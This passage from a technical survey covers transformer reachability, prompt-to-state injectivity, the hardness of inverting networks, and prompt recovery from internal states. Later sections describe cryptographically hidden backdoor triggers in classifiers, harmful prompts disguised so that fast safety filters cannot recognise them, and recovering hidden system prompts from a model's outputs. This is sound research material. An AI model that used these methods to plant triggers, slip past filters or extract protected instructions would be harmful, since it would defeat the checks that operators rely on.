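A bias term can also let a token inside the hull score highest. If we leave E at (½, 0) and add 0.5 to its score, it scores highest at states close to zero, though its probability never exceeds 32 per cent. But if a final RMSNorm without learned weights fixes the length of the state at √2, the state cannot be close to zero, and one of the corner tokens always scores highest.

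The evidence that this happens in trained models comes mostly from small ones. Demeter and colleagues trained recurrent networks, which predate the transformer, with 50, 100 and 200 dimensions, and used an approximate method to find words inside the hull. In one design, the number of such words fell from 6,155 to 2,064 as the dimension rose from 50 to 200. More dimensions help because they give a vector more directions in which to stick out from the rest. Grivas and colleagues expect no unreachable tokens among 10,000 randomly placed vectors once there are more than about 30 dimensions.

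The 13 translation models found to have unreachable tokens all came from one family and had 512 dimensions and a bias term. The seven language models in the same study had none, and *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) finds none in two more language models using the same code.

These tests include states that no prompt produces, which is enough for some purposes. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) assumes that every output is reachable from some setting of the internal states at each layer, and cites Grivas and colleagues for the claim that this seems to hold in practice. The test covers only the last layer, but the surjectivity theorem can extend the result to earlier layers of a Pre-LayerNorm transformer, since some setting of their states produces any vector required at the last layer. Neither result shows that a prompt can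 produce that setting.

### Steering a model with a prompt

Control theory studies how an outside signal can drive a system to a chosen state. *What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) applies it to language models under greedy decoding. The user adds a control prompt u in front of a fixed text x₀. The reachable set of x₀ contains every output that some u produces. The model is "output controllable" if, for every x₀, this set contains all strings.

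No model with a limited window can be controllable in this sense, by the counting argument, so Bhargava and colleagues also define a statistical version. A model is k-ε controllable on a collection of fixed texts paired with target outputs if, for at least a fraction 1 − ε of the pairs, some prompt of at most k tokens makes the model produce the target. *Taming AI Bots* (2023) had earlier defined controllability only for "meaningful sentences", requiring that each have a prompt that makes it almost certain to be the output. Unreachable gibberish doesn't count against a model under this definition, but Bhargava and colleagues object that it leaves out unusual inputs and outputs.

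Their main theorem concerns a single softmax attention layer without a residual connection. The inputs are k control vectors of limited length, followed by fixed vectors, and the target is a set of output vectors at the fixed positions. Each output is a weighted average, with one part from the control vectors and one from the fixed vectors. If the fixed part points partly away from the target, the control part must cancel that component. Both parts have the same softmax denominator, which drops out of the comparison. No control input can reach the target if

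‖the component to cancel‖ > k · γ,

where the component is measured with no control vectors present. The number γ depends on the layer's weights, the fixed vectors and the maximum length of a control vector.

The limit grows in proportion to k, so longer prompts can cancel more. For example, suppose one fixed vector has an attention score of 0 and each control vector has a score of at most 2. The fixed vector then receives at least 1/(1 + k·e²) of the total weight. This minimum shrinks as k grows but never reaches zero. It is about 1.3 per cent for k = 10 and 0.14 per cent for k = 100.

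This theorem holds for any weights, including trained ones, but it can only show that a target is unreachable. It also doesn't cover a whole transformer, where residual connections and multiple layers affect which outputs are reachable. For trained models, Bhargava and colleagues rely on searches, which targeted only single tokens. When the target was the actual next token of a Wikipedia passage, the searches found a prompt of at most ten tokens that produced it in over 97 per cent of cases.

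### Prompts as programs

Some stronger positive results treat the prompt as a program. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) summarises several. Qiu and colleagues (2025) construct a transformer that can carry out any computation given the right prompt. Petrov and colleagues (2024), among others, design transformers that can be prompted to approximate any function in certain classes. Both results depend on specially built weights, so they do not apply to models trained on ordinary text.

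*Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (2026) closes part of this gap by proving that publicly available language models can simulate any computation, given a suitable system prompt in natural language. Untrained models with random weights can too, but they need a specially constructed codebook that translates between the computation's symbols and the model's tokens.

Universality doesn't contradict the counting argument. A fixed window allows only finitely many prompts, so universal computation needs a decoding procedure that lets the text outgrow the window. Even then, most strings have no program shorter than themselves, although a short program can print some long strings, such as a thousand repetitions of the same word. A universal model can also compute a target string without replying with exactly that string, because the reply may include intermediate steps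 before the answer or give the answer in code, using a codebook.

Yu and colleagues prove that, for certain sets of questions, no transformer with fixed weights can produce every possible set of answers when the same prompt is used for every question and its length is at most polynomial in the length of the answers. Counting shows how this can happen. There are about 10⁴⁷ prompts of up to ten GPT-2 tokens, but 157 yes-or-no questions have about 1.8 × 10⁴⁷ possible sets of answers, so at least one set has no prompt of that length that produces it.

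Yu and colleagues show that when the prompt is much longer than the task, the model will, with high probability, give the same answer to all questions of the same length that end in the same token.

### What remains unproved for short texts

The counting argument does not rule out any text when the output is a single reply at most as long as the prompt. No known theorem shows whether a trained model can produce every short text.

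The method behind the "almost always" theorems cannot fill this gap. With some weights, a model chooses the same token after every prompt, by a clear margin. Since the window allows only finitely many prompts, a small enough change to the weights leaves all these choices unchanged. The weights that produce the same output for every prompt therefore have positive volume, so it is not true that almost all models can reach every short text. A proof for trained models would have to use some property that training gives the weights.

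A general proof that some short texts are unreachable would also have to use the model's particular weights, since a transformer built to copy part of its prompt could produce every short text. Meyer and colleagues leave lower bounds on the number of reachable texts to future work. For now, the practical way to prove that a trained model can produce a given short text is to find a prompt that produces it. Proving that it can't would require checking every prompt or finding a new argument about that model's weights.

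## Proofs that different prompts leave different internal states

Nikolaou and colleagues study the map from prompts of at most K tokens to the model's internal state at the last position after the last layer, which is a vector of d real numbers. They prove that if a model's weights start at random and then go through any finite number of gradient steps, then with probability one, no two of these prompts produce the same state.

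The proof fixes two prompts, s and t, and treats the weights θ as the variable. Let h(θ) be the squared distance between the two prompts' internal states, so the prompts collide when h(θ) = 0. The proof shows that the weights where this happens form a set of zero volume, so randomly initialized weights almost surely fall outside it, and that training does not move them onto it.

### Why two states rarely coincide

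A function is real-analytic if, near every point, it equals a convergent power series. Polynomials and exponentials are analytic. So are sums, products and compositions of analytic functions, and their quotients where the denominator is never zero. A transformer uses only such operations. Its matrix products are polynomials, softmax divides exponentials by a positive sum, and the constant ε keeps the square root in LayerNorm away from zero. So h is an analytic function of the weights.

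An analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. It can't be zero throughout some region and nonzero elsewhere, because its power series inside that region would have only zero coefficients, and that series determines the function everywhere else.

A model with a single weight w shows why analyticity matters. Suppose it computes GELU(wx), and two prompts correspond to x = 1 and x = 2. Their outputs coincide only at w = 0 and at one point near w = −0.51, where both are about −0.156. A weight drawn from a continuous distribution has probability zero of hitting either point. If we replace GELU with ReLU, which is not analytic, both outputs are zero for every negative w, so the prompts collide on half of the real line.

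### A setting that separates each pair

The proof must still show that h is not zero everywhere. For each pair of prompts, finding one setting of the weights with h(θ) > 0 is enough, even if no trained model would have those weights.

If the prompts differ in their last token or in length, we can set all the weights inside the blocks to zero. Each block then returns its input, so the last state is the embedding of the last token plus the vector that GPT-2-style models add for its position. We can choose the embeddings and position vectors so that this sum differs between the two prompts.

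Two different prompts with the same length and last token must differ somewhere earlier. For this case, Nikolaou and colleagues use one attention head in the first block and switch off everything else. A position vector marks the first place where the prompts differ, and the head directs most of its attention there. The token at that place in s has a component that the head copies to the last position. In a 1,000-token prompt, a score of about 8 at the marked place and 0 elsewhere gives that place 75 per cent of the attention, which is just enough to outweigh any copies of the component elsewhere in the prompt. The construction requires d to be at least 4, which is true of every practical model.

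The published construction has a small error. It also gives the component to the shared last token, so it fails if t has that token at the marked place. For example, with s = "b a" and t = "a a", both a and b receive the component, so the head copies the same thing from both prompts. Swapping s and t fixes the proof.

The result for one pair of prompts extends to all pairs. GPT-2 accepts about 10⁴⁸¹⁴ prompts, which form roughly 10⁹⁶²⁸ pairs. Each pair has its own zero-volume set of bad weights, and the union of finitely many such sets also has zero volume.

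### Why gradient steps do not create collisions

A gradient step replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the training loss and η is the step size. It could in principle move weights drawn from a continuous distribution into a set of measure zero. For example, with a single weight, loss θ²/2 and η = 1, every starting weight moves to exactly 0. If two different prompts produced the same internal state at θ = 0, random initialization would not prevent that collision after training.

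The determinant of the step's derivative measures how much the step stretches or shrinks small volumes. A step can flatten a region only where this determinant is zero. The determinant is itself an analytic function of the weights, so again one setting where it is not zero is enough. Nikolaou and colleagues compute it with all weights at zero and obtain

(1 − η²‖v‖²)^d,

where v is the difference between equal probabilities for all tokens and the target probabilities. The length of v is always below one, so the determinant is positive for any η between 0 and 1.

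Each step is therefore locally reversible outside a set of zero volume. It turns a distribution with a density into another with a density, so the new weights still fall outside the collision set with probability one. The same holds after any finite number of steps, but the argument does not extend to the limit of infinitely many. For example, if each step halves a weight, the weight's distribution has a density after every step, but the weight still converges to 0.

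### Which models and training runs this covers

The theorem covers training on single examples, on batches and on the full dataset, in any order. It assumes an analytic activation function. Nikolaou and colleagues survey 18 model families, including Llama 3, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and find that all of them use one.

Their survey considers only the activation function, however. Several of these models are mixtures of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of many feed-forward networks. The state can jump when the router switches experts, so it is not analytic in the weights. The proof looks easy to extend to these models. For any fixed choice of experts the state is analytic, and there are finitely many choices. The weight settings that separate the prompts work for every choice because they set the feed-forward weights to zero. The same reasoning applies to ReLU, where each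 unit is either on or off.

The assumptions about training are harder to match to practice. In most models the LayerNorm scales start at exactly one, so the starting weights do not have a density over the whole parameter space. Most developers also train with Adam or a variant, which divides each coordinate of an averaged gradient by a running estimate of that coordinate's size. The determinant calculation is for plain gradient descent and does not carry over directly to these optimizers.

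A simpler argument gives nearly the same conclusion for any optimiser. Suppose the current weights separate all prompts, and the optimiser moves them in a fixed direction by an amount proportional to the step size η. The squared distance between the states of any two different prompts is then an analytic function of η. It is positive at η = 0, so it can be zero only at isolated values of η, whatever the direction. The starting weights separate all prompts with probability one, since the separating settings work with LayerNorm scales of one. This result is slightly weaker than the theorem, because a fixed step size such as 0.0003 could in principle be one of those isolated values.

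The assumption about positions matters more. The theorem covers models that learn a separate vector for each position, as GPT-2 does. Llama and Mistral use rotary positions, which affect how much attention each token receives but not the vectors that attention averages. In these models, the prompts "a" and "a a" leave the same internal state for every setting of the weights. Every token is the same, so all positions start with the same vector. Any weighted average of identical vectors is that vector, so the positions stay identical through every layer.

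The tokenizers for these models usually put a start marker before the text. The marker breaks this tie because its share of the attention can depend on how many tokens follow. A proof for rotary models would have to assume such a marker and find new parameter settings that separate the prompts.

Engineers also sometimes create exact collisions by accident when they add several tokens to a trained model and give them all the same initial embedding. Until further training separates these embeddings, prompts that differ only in which of the new tokens they use have identical states.

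### All the states, or only the last

Sutter and colleagues prove that the map from a prompt to all the states in a layer, one vector per token, is almost surely injective when the weights are random. They do not consider training. They need this property as an assumption in an argument about methods for interpreting models.

Sutter and colleagues' map is easier to handle because it keeps much more information. Two prompts of different lengths cannot collide, since they produce different numbers of vectors, so the proof can leave out position vectors. Sutter and colleagues note that a result for a single position would need position vectors, and they conjecture that this result holds. For example, without position vectors, the prompts "a" and "a a" have the same last vector at each layer, even though the first prompt produces one vector per layer and the second produces two.

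Injectivity at the last position is the stronger statement, and it matters more for generation because the model predicts the next token from the state at that position alone.

### From states to next-token probabilities

Different states can give the same probabilities. For example, adding the same number to every coordinate of a state doesn't change the output of the final LayerNorm. Hu and colleagues sketch a proof that the map from prompts to next-token probabilities is still almost surely injective under the same assumptions. They present this as an immediate consequence of the earlier proof.

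The output layer is also analytic, so the proof only needs to extend the parameter settings that separate the two prompts. Let a and b be the two prompts' last states after the final normalisation. Hu and colleagues suggest using a as the stored vector for one token, b for another, and zero for all the rest. The first prompt then gives these two tokens the scores a·a and a·b, and the second gives them a·b and b·b. Because a third token's score is zero for both prompts, the probabilities can match only if a·a = a·b = b·b. In that case ‖a − b‖² = a·a − 2a·b + b·b = 0, so a and b are equal.

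The settings from the original proof keep a and b different because LayerNorm with ε maps two vectors to the same output only when they differ by the same amount in every coordinate. The states in those settings do not differ in this way.

Hu and colleagues use this result to show that a model's responses can identify a hidden system prompt, the instructions that a developer places before the user's text. The true prompt gives the lowest average loss on responses generated under it, and no other prompt does equally well because every other prompt gives different probabilities. The argument assumes unlimited responses sampled from the model's unfiltered probabilities. With a finite sample, two prompts whose probabilities differ only slightly may be impossible to tell apart.

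### Distinct states can still be very close

These theorems, like the earlier ones, assume exact real numbers. A computer can store only finitely many settings of the weights, and a finite set has zero volume. A theorem that rules out collisions for almost all weights could therefore be true even if collisions occurred at every setting a computer can store.

Rounding merges only states that were already very close, so whether two states remain different after rounding depends on the distance between their exact values. Nikolaou and colleagues looked for collisions in trained models, including some with weights rounded to four bits, and found none. The theorem gives no minimum distance between states. Any finite set of different states has a smallest distance, but that distance can be any positive number, however small.

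In the one-weight GELU model, for example, if w is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, the two outputs coincide with probability zero but come within 0.001 of each other about 0.5 per cent of the time. A real model has so many pairs of prompts that even very rare near-collisions must occur.

We can put a number on this by packing balls. Suppose N prompts have states of length at most R, and no two states are closer than m. Balls of radius m/2 around the states do not overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius R + m/2. Comparing volumes gives

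m ≤ 2R / (N^(1/d) − 1).

The smallest GPT-2 model has d = 768 and about 10⁴⁸¹⁴ prompts, so some pair of states must be at most about a millionth of R apart. For Llama-3.1-8B, with 4,096 coordinates and a window of 131,072 tokens, the closest pair must be at most about 10⁻¹⁶³ of R apart, which is far too small for the model's arithmetic to resolve. No useful minimum distance can therefore hold for all prompts of a long-context model. However, the closest pairs may well come from gibberish prompts, and the bound does not determine how far apart the states are for prompts that people actually write.

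*Transformers need glasses!* (Barbero et al., 2024) compares a long sequence with the same sequence with its last token repeated once more. If the influence of position fades with distance, the internal states at the last token of each sequence come arbitrarily close as the sequences grow. It adds that the low-precision number formats common in language models make the two states even harder to tell apart.

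Rounding can make an attention head give the same output for different inputs. For example, a head that averages its inputs returns n/(n + 1) when given a 0 followed by n ones. Adding another 1 increases the output by 1/((n + 1)(n + 2)), which is about 0.0001 when n is 100. In exact arithmetic, every count gives a different output. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, the output rounds to exactly 1 for every n above 511.

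This is consistent with the injectivity theorem, which fixes the maximum prompt length in advance. The smallest distance between the states of different prompts is positive for each maximum length, but it can shrink towards zero as that length grows. In practice, it may not be possible to tell from a state how many times a long prompt repeats a token, even when the rest of the prompt is easy to recover.

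### Where text itself becomes many-to-one

The theorem's inputs are token sequences, and several of these can spell the same text. If a vocabulary contains every fragment of a ten-letter word, there are 512 ways to split the word into tokens, and each gives a different state. A tokenizer normally picks one split by a fixed rule. Anyone who recovers the tokens can join them to get the text, whichever split was used. But someone who looks for a known text by comparing states must split it the same way the original prompt was split.

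Tokenization can also merge inputs. Some tokenizers standardise characters before splitting the text, for instance by treating an accented letter and the same letter followed by a separate accent mark as identical. Texts that differ only in this way become the same token sequence, so they have the same state in any model. Injectivity from text to states therefore also requires a tokenizer that gives different texts different token sequences.

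Greedy decoding gives many different prompts the same next token. On average, about 2 × 10⁴² of GPT-2's prompts of up to ten tokens share each possible next token. When Nikolaou and colleagues put 10,000 different Wikipedia passages before "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy", the models continued with "dog" every time, but their internal states differed from passage to passage.

If two different prompts produce the same internal state, a slight change to the weights typically makes the states differ. But two prompts that give the same next token under greedy decoding will still do so after the change if that token scores well above every other token after both prompts.

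## Proofs that an input can exist and still be infeasible to find

Even if an internal state comes from exactly one prompt, or a transformer layer can output every vector, finding the input that produces a given state or vector may be infeasible. Several proofs show how hard this search can be. Almost all of them assume that some well-studied problem has no fast solution, and two of these assumptions turned out to be false in October 2026.

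### A network with a hidden input

A hash function is a fixed, public procedure that turns any input into a short string of bits. Computing a hash takes microseconds. For a good hash function, nobody knows a faster way to find an input that produces a given hash than guessing inputs and checking them.

We can build such a function into a network that takes 256 bits and outputs one bit. We pick a secret input s at random, compute its 128-bit hash and store that hash in the network. The network hashes its input and outputs 1 if the result equals the stored hash, and 0 otherwise. ReLU units are enough for this. For bits a and b, ReLU(a + b − 1) computes AND and 1 − a computes NOT, and these two operations suffice to build any hash function. A last unit, ReLU(number of matching bits − 127), outputs 1 only when all 128 bits match.

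The output 1 has a preimage, because s produces it. But each guess succeeds with probability about 2⁻¹²⁸, so someone who does not know s needs about 2¹²⁸ guesses. At 10¹⁸ guesses a second, that takes about 10¹³ years, nearly 800 times the age of the universe. Reading the weights doesn't help, because they contain only the hash. The secret does have to be hard to guess, because at the same rate, trying every ten-digit number would take only ten nanoseconds.

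An input can be infeasible to find even when the map is one-to-one and onto. For example, the map that sends x to the remainder of 3ˣ after division by 7 takes the inputs 1 to 6 to 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, so each of these outputs has exactly one preimage. With a suitable 600-digit prime in place of 7 and a suitable base in place of 3, a computer can still find the remainder in a fraction of a second, but no published method can recover x on existing machines.

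### When even existence is hard to decide

We knew the hash network had a preimage because we put it there. For an arbitrary network, even deciding whether a given output has a preimage can be hard.

Computer scientists often judge how hard a problem is by comparing it with 3-SAT. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "p or q or not r", and the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause. A computer can check a proposed choice quickly, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some power of the formula's size. Problems with this property form the class NP, and problems that a computer can solve quickly form the class P. 3-SAT is NP-complete, so a quick method for solving it would give a quick method for every problem in NP. Most researchers believe that P and NP differ, which would mean that no such method exists, but nobody has proved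 it.

Lei, Jalal and colleagues (2019), in *Inverting Deep Generative models, One layer at a time*, prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether a two-layer ReLU network with inputs of 1 and −1 can produce a given number. A construction by Duman Keles and Hegde (2023), in *On the Fine-Grained Hardness of Inverting Generative Models*, makes the reason easy to see. They write true as 1 and false as −1 and give each clause one unit. The unit for "p or q or not r" computes

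ReLU(−p − q + r − 2).

This is 1 when p and q are false and r is true, the only case that violates the clause, and 0 in the other seven. The second layer adds up the units, so the output is the number of violated clauses. The output 0 therefore has a preimage exactly when the formula has a solution. Accepting any output within ½ of 0 makes the problem no easier, because the output is a whole number and would have to be 0.

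The construction fails if the inputs can be any real numbers, because the all-zero input gives 0 for every formula, including unsatisfiable ones. The fix is to clip each input to the range from −1 to 1 and add a second output, the sum of the clipped inputs' absolute values. With n inputs, the target (0, n) forces every clipped input to be 1 or −1. Lei and colleagues prove NP-completeness for four-layer networks with real inputs and two outputs.

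These results do not apply to maps already known to be onto, because a preimage always exists and there is nothing to decide. The map from input vectors to output vectors in a Pre-LayerNorm transformer is one such map. Finding a preimage under it means finding a fixed point that Brouwer's theorem guarantees. In 1994 Papadimitriou defined PPAD, a class of search problems whose hardest members include approximating Brouwer fixed points in general, and no fast algorithm is known for these. Nobody seems to have shown whether the layers of trained transformers are among the hard cases.

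### What solvers can settle for small networks

Much of the difficulty comes from the number of ways the ReLU units can be on or off. Each unit either passes its input on or outputs zero. Lei and colleagues note that if we knew which units were on, we would only have to solve a linear system. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, possible on-off patterns.

*Reluplex* (2017) introduced an exact solver that avoids trying most of the on/off combinations of a network's ReLU units. It handles questions such as whether any input in a given region leads to an output in another, a problem the paper proves to be NP-complete. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) explains that the solver first sets the ReLU constraints aside and works on the linear part. It then derives bounds, which often show that a unit must be on or must be off, and splits the problem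 into cases only when necessary. Its developers used it to prove properties of a family of 45 aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLU units each. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) is a more recent framework for convolutional networks, which are common in image processing.

When an exact solver finishes, it has either found an input or proved that there is none. Bounding tools are faster but can leave the matter open. Suppose a network computes

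y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂),

with both inputs between 0 and 1. The first term lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so y lies between −1 and 2. This proves that the output 3 has no preimage. It doesn't settle the output −0.5. If we split the inputs into two cases, y equals 2x₂ when x₁ is at least x₂, and x₁ + x₂ otherwise. It is never negative, so −0.5 has no preimage either.

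Bounds can also be computed backwards, from outputs to inputs. In the example, every input that gives y ≥ 1.5 has x₁ ≥ 0.5 and x₂ ≥ 0.75. *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (Kotha et al., 2023) computes outer bounds of this kind for larger networks. If the bounded region is empty, no preimage exists, but a nonempty region may not contain one, since it can include inputs that don't give the desired output. In the example, the point (0.5, 0.75) is within the bounds but gives only 1.25. *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska, 2023) computes inner regions, where every point is guaranteed to give the desired output.

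Language models are much larger than the networks that exact solvers handle. Mistral-7B has about 459,000 feed-forward units per prompt token. These units use a smooth activation function instead of ReLU, so they have no on-off patterns to enumerate.

### Triggers that only their maker can find

The hash network has a special input among 2²⁵⁶ possibilities. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir show how to place such an input next to every ordinary input of a classifier, a network that maps vectors to labels.

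Whoever trains a classifier can use digital signatures to hide a backdoor in it. The holder of a secret key can sign any message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The trainer adds a part that checks whether the fine details of an input contain a valid signature for the rest of it. If they do, the classifier outputs the label the trainer chose. Someone who can only query the classifier cannot tell it from one without the backdoor or find an input that triggers it. Someone who reads the weights might notice the check, but would still need the secret key to pass it.

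The proof assumes that secure signatures exist, which is true if one-way functions exist. One-way functions are easy to compute but infeasible to invert on typical inputs. Their existence would imply that P ≠ NP, but the converse is unknown, so their existence is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP.

Another construction in the same paper hides the trigger even from someone who has all the weights. It applies to one training method, random Fourier features, and the maker tampers only with the random numbers that the method starts from. The proof assumes that learning with errors is hard, meaning that it is hard to recover a secret vector from many linear equations whose right-hand sides contain small errors.

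### Prompts that a fast filter cannot recognise

*Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) proves that when a filter has much less computing time than the model, an attacker may be able to easily make a harmful prompt that the filter can't recognise.

The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but take a large, fixed number of steps to solve, even with many computers working in parallel. In the original kind, the solver squares a number, keeps the remainder after division by n, and repeats this many times. Suppose n is 55 and the solver has to start with 2 and square a million times. Someone who knows that 55 = 5 × 11 can use a theorem of Euler's to get the same answer in four squarings, which give 4, 16, 36 and 31. In a real puzzle, n is the product of two enormous primes, and the assumption is that nobody can take the shortcut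 without knowing them.

The theorem shows that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a model and a source of harmful prompts such that no filter running much faster than the model can distinguish the harmful prompts from the innocent ones. The filter fails because it doesn't have time to solve a puzzle that the model can solve. The proof also assumes that one-way functions exist.

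Ball and colleagues construct their model specially, and the theorem does not show that any normally trained model behaves like it. They argue that a filter designed without access to a model's internals should work for every model, including theirs. That is a fair requirement for a regulator who has to approve models without inspecting them, but a company filtering its own model only has to deal with that model and can give the filter more time.

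A companion theorem covers filters that read the model's output. It holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model, but Ball and colleagues also construct the measure of harm for this theorem, and evaluating that measure takes far longer than running either the filter or the model.

### The assumptions after the 2026 results

Duman Keles and Hegde proved lower bounds on the time needed to invert a ReLU network. Their proofs assume either the Exponential Time Hypothesis, under which solving 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(εn) steps for some fixed ε above zero, or a stronger version called SETH. Under SETH, no method can decide in substantially fewer than 2ⁿ steps whether a target is an output of a ReLU network with n inputs. They proved similar bounds for coming close to a target, using SETH for some measures of distance and the weaker hypothesis for Euclidean distance.

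Both hypotheses are false. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, describe the algorithms by OpenAI and Anthropic that refuted them, which take

2^O(n log log n / √(log n))

steps. The bounds that Duman Keles and Hegde derived have therefore lost their support. The NP-completeness results have not, since P versus NP remains open.

Slightly weaker bounds can replace the lost ones. Brunner and colleagues return to a hypothesis from 1990, equivalent to saying that 3-SAT cannot be solved in 2^(n^c) steps for any fixed c below 1. The new algorithms don't contradict it. The construction with one unit per clause uses one input for each variable, so under this hypothesis exact inversion cannot be done in 2^(n^c) steps either. The Euclidean bound should hold in a similar form, because one of its two proofs starts from Vertex Cover, a graph problem, and Brunner and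 colleagues extend their hypothesis to that problem.

The refutation does not make any search faster in practice. Even if we ignore the constant hidden in the O, the exponent for a million variables is still about 97 per cent of n. In *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, Majdoddin (2026) estimates that an improved version of the algorithm overtakes older methods on general formulas only beyond about 2^(8.6 billion) variables. One could write the search for the hash network's secret as a 3-SAT formula, but it would have far fewer variables than that.

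The cryptographic results of November and December 2026 bear more directly on the assumptions behind triggers and filters, but none of the published ones refutes them. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (Cryptography Incident Review Group, 2026) describes Anthropic's main lattice result as a quantum algorithm for certain structured lattices. Ordinary learning with errors uses lattices without that structure.

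*Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), released on December 5, announced weaknesses that are less clear because it did not name the algorithms affected. If one of these weaknesses led to a fast way of factoring large numbers, the squaring puzzles would fail. Ball and colleagues' theorem could still hold, because they list alternatives based on a version of learning with errors. The signature construction is even more robust, because it needs only one secure signature scheme of any kind.

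### Worst cases and typical cases

A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for every instance would imply P = NP. Fast algorithms may still exist for nearly all the instances that arise in practice.

Lei and colleagues prove that inverting a ReLU network is NP-hard in general, but easy with high probability if the weights are random and each layer has at least 2.1 times as many units as the one before. Suppose a layer has 10,000 inputs and 21,000 units. For a given input, each unit is on with probability one half, so about 10,500 are on. Each of these gives one exact linear equation for the inputs, and 10,000 equations are enough. The number of units that are on would have to be about seven standard deviations below its mean to fall short of that. We can therefore solve for the last layer's inputs, then for those of the layer before, and so on.

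The theorem covers only outputs that some input is known to produce. With noisy outputs, the guaranteed accuracy can also fall quickly with depth, because the error bound is multiplied by a constant at each layer. The theorem shows that NP-hardness is not evidence that trained transformers are hard to invert, but it does not show that they are easy to invert, because they have neither random weights nor steadily widening layers.

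Jiang and Haghtalab add that worst-case hardness gives no meaningful assurance of safety, because attackers need to succeed only some of the time and may have a lot of computing power. They take the many successful attacks as a sign that computational difficulty rarely stops attackers in practice. For many target outputs, there is also an obvious input to try, such as a request to repeat the text.

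In the cryptographic constructions, the input is hard to find for typical secrets as well as for the worst ones, but these results cover only networks where someone has built in the hash, signature or puzzle. Nobody has shown that ordinary training produces anything similar.

NP-hardness also doesn't establish how hard any single model is to invert. It describes how the effort grows with network size, whereas a given language model has a fixed size and a finite list of prompts. A useful claim that one model is hard to invert would need to estimate the number of steps, like the 2¹²⁸ guesses for the hash network. Nobody has proved such an estimate for recovering a prompt from its last internal state, or proved that a fast method exists.

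## Experiments with access to internal states

The injectivity theorem gives no minimum distance between the states that different prompts produce, and no method for recovering a prompt from its state. Several groups have measured these distances in trained models and tried to recover prompts. Success at recovery has depended mostly on whether they had the state at every token position or only the last one.

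### Searching for collisions

Nikolaou and colleagues collected 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, Python code and two large text collections, C4 and The Pile. For each model, they compared the last-position states of every pair of prompts, about 5 billion pairs. They counted two states as a collision if they were less than 0.000001 apart, and found no collisions in any layer of any model.

| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
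|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| TinyStories-33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |

Even the smallest distance is about a thousand times the threshold. The distances grow with depth, but this doesn't necessarily make prompts easier to tell apart in later layers, because the distances are absolute and the norms of the states usually grow too as each block adds to them.

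Since 100,000 prompts produced no collision, we can be fairly confident that two prompts drawn at random from these sources collide at most a few times in a billion. This is good evidence about ordinary text but poor evidence about strange prompts, such as long runs of one repeated token, whose states we have theoretical reasons to expect to be very close. The packing argument shows that in a model with a long context window, some pairs must be too close for the computer's arithmetic to separate, but a sample of this size has practically no chance of containing such a pair.

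Nikolaou and colleagues also ran a more targeted test on GPT-2 Small and Gemma-3-1B. They took the ten prompts whose states were closest together, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, and again found no collisions. They report over 343 billion pairs per model. That number fits Gemma, whose 262,144 tokens give about 34.4 billion pairs of continuations for each prompt, but the same calculation for GPT-2 gives a total of only about 12.6 billion. The count seems to cover only pairs that share a prompt and differ in their last token. Those are the pairs that matter for recovering a prompt one token at a time, but they all come from just ten prompts.

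### Rounding the weights and rounding the states

Nikolaou and colleagues also found no collisions in models with weights quantised (rounded) to four or eight bits. They report that quantisation more than doubles the minimum distance. Their figures support this at eight bits, but at four bits the distance in Llama-3.1-8B rises from 1.274 to 2.281, which is less than double. The starting value of 1.274 is also about twice the 0.620 they give for the same model and layer in the main test.

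Quantising the weights produces a slightly different model, but the computer can still calculate that model's states at higher precision, so this does not test the effect of rounding the states. Rounding merges two states only if each coordinate rounds to the same value in both.

For example, suppose two states with 4,096 coordinates are 0.001 apart, with the difference spread evenly at about 0.000016 per coordinate. If a system stores each coordinate to the nearest 0.001, about 64 coordinates will still round differently, so the states remain distinct. If it stores them to the nearest 0.1, fewer than one coordinate will round differently on average, and the states will merge about half the time. So rounding has to be much coarser than the distance between two states before it is likely to merge them.

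### SipIt, one token at a time

Nikolaou and colleagues use injectivity to build SipIt, an algorithm that recovers the input text from a model's internal states. It requires the model's weights and the states at every position in one layer. Each state depends only on the tokens up to its position, so someone who knows the earlier tokens can try each possible next token and see which one reproduces the observed state.

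We can follow the steps with the earlier three-token vocabulary, where a = (1, 2), b = (2, 0) and c = (0, 1). Suppose a toy layer adds to each embedding the average of all embeddings up to and including that one. Someone enters a two-token prompt, and we observe the states (4, 0) and (2.5, 3).

| Candidate | State at position 1 | State at position 2, if the first token is b |
|---|---|---|
| a | (2, 4) | (2.5, 3) |
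| b | (4, 0) | (4, 0) |
| c | (0, 2) | (1, 1.5) |

The first observed state matches b. With b as the first token, the second state matches a, so the prompt is "b a". This takes at most six trials. For a prompt of T tokens and a vocabulary of size |V|, the search takes at most T·|V| trials, or about a million for a 20-token GPT-2 prompt.

Nikolaou and colleagues also prove that SipIt tolerates error in the observed states, as long as the error at each position is smaller than half the distance between the two closest candidates. In the example, the closest candidates at position 2 are a and c, which are 2.12 apart. If the error is less than 1.06, the observed state is still closer to (2.5, 3) than to any other candidate.

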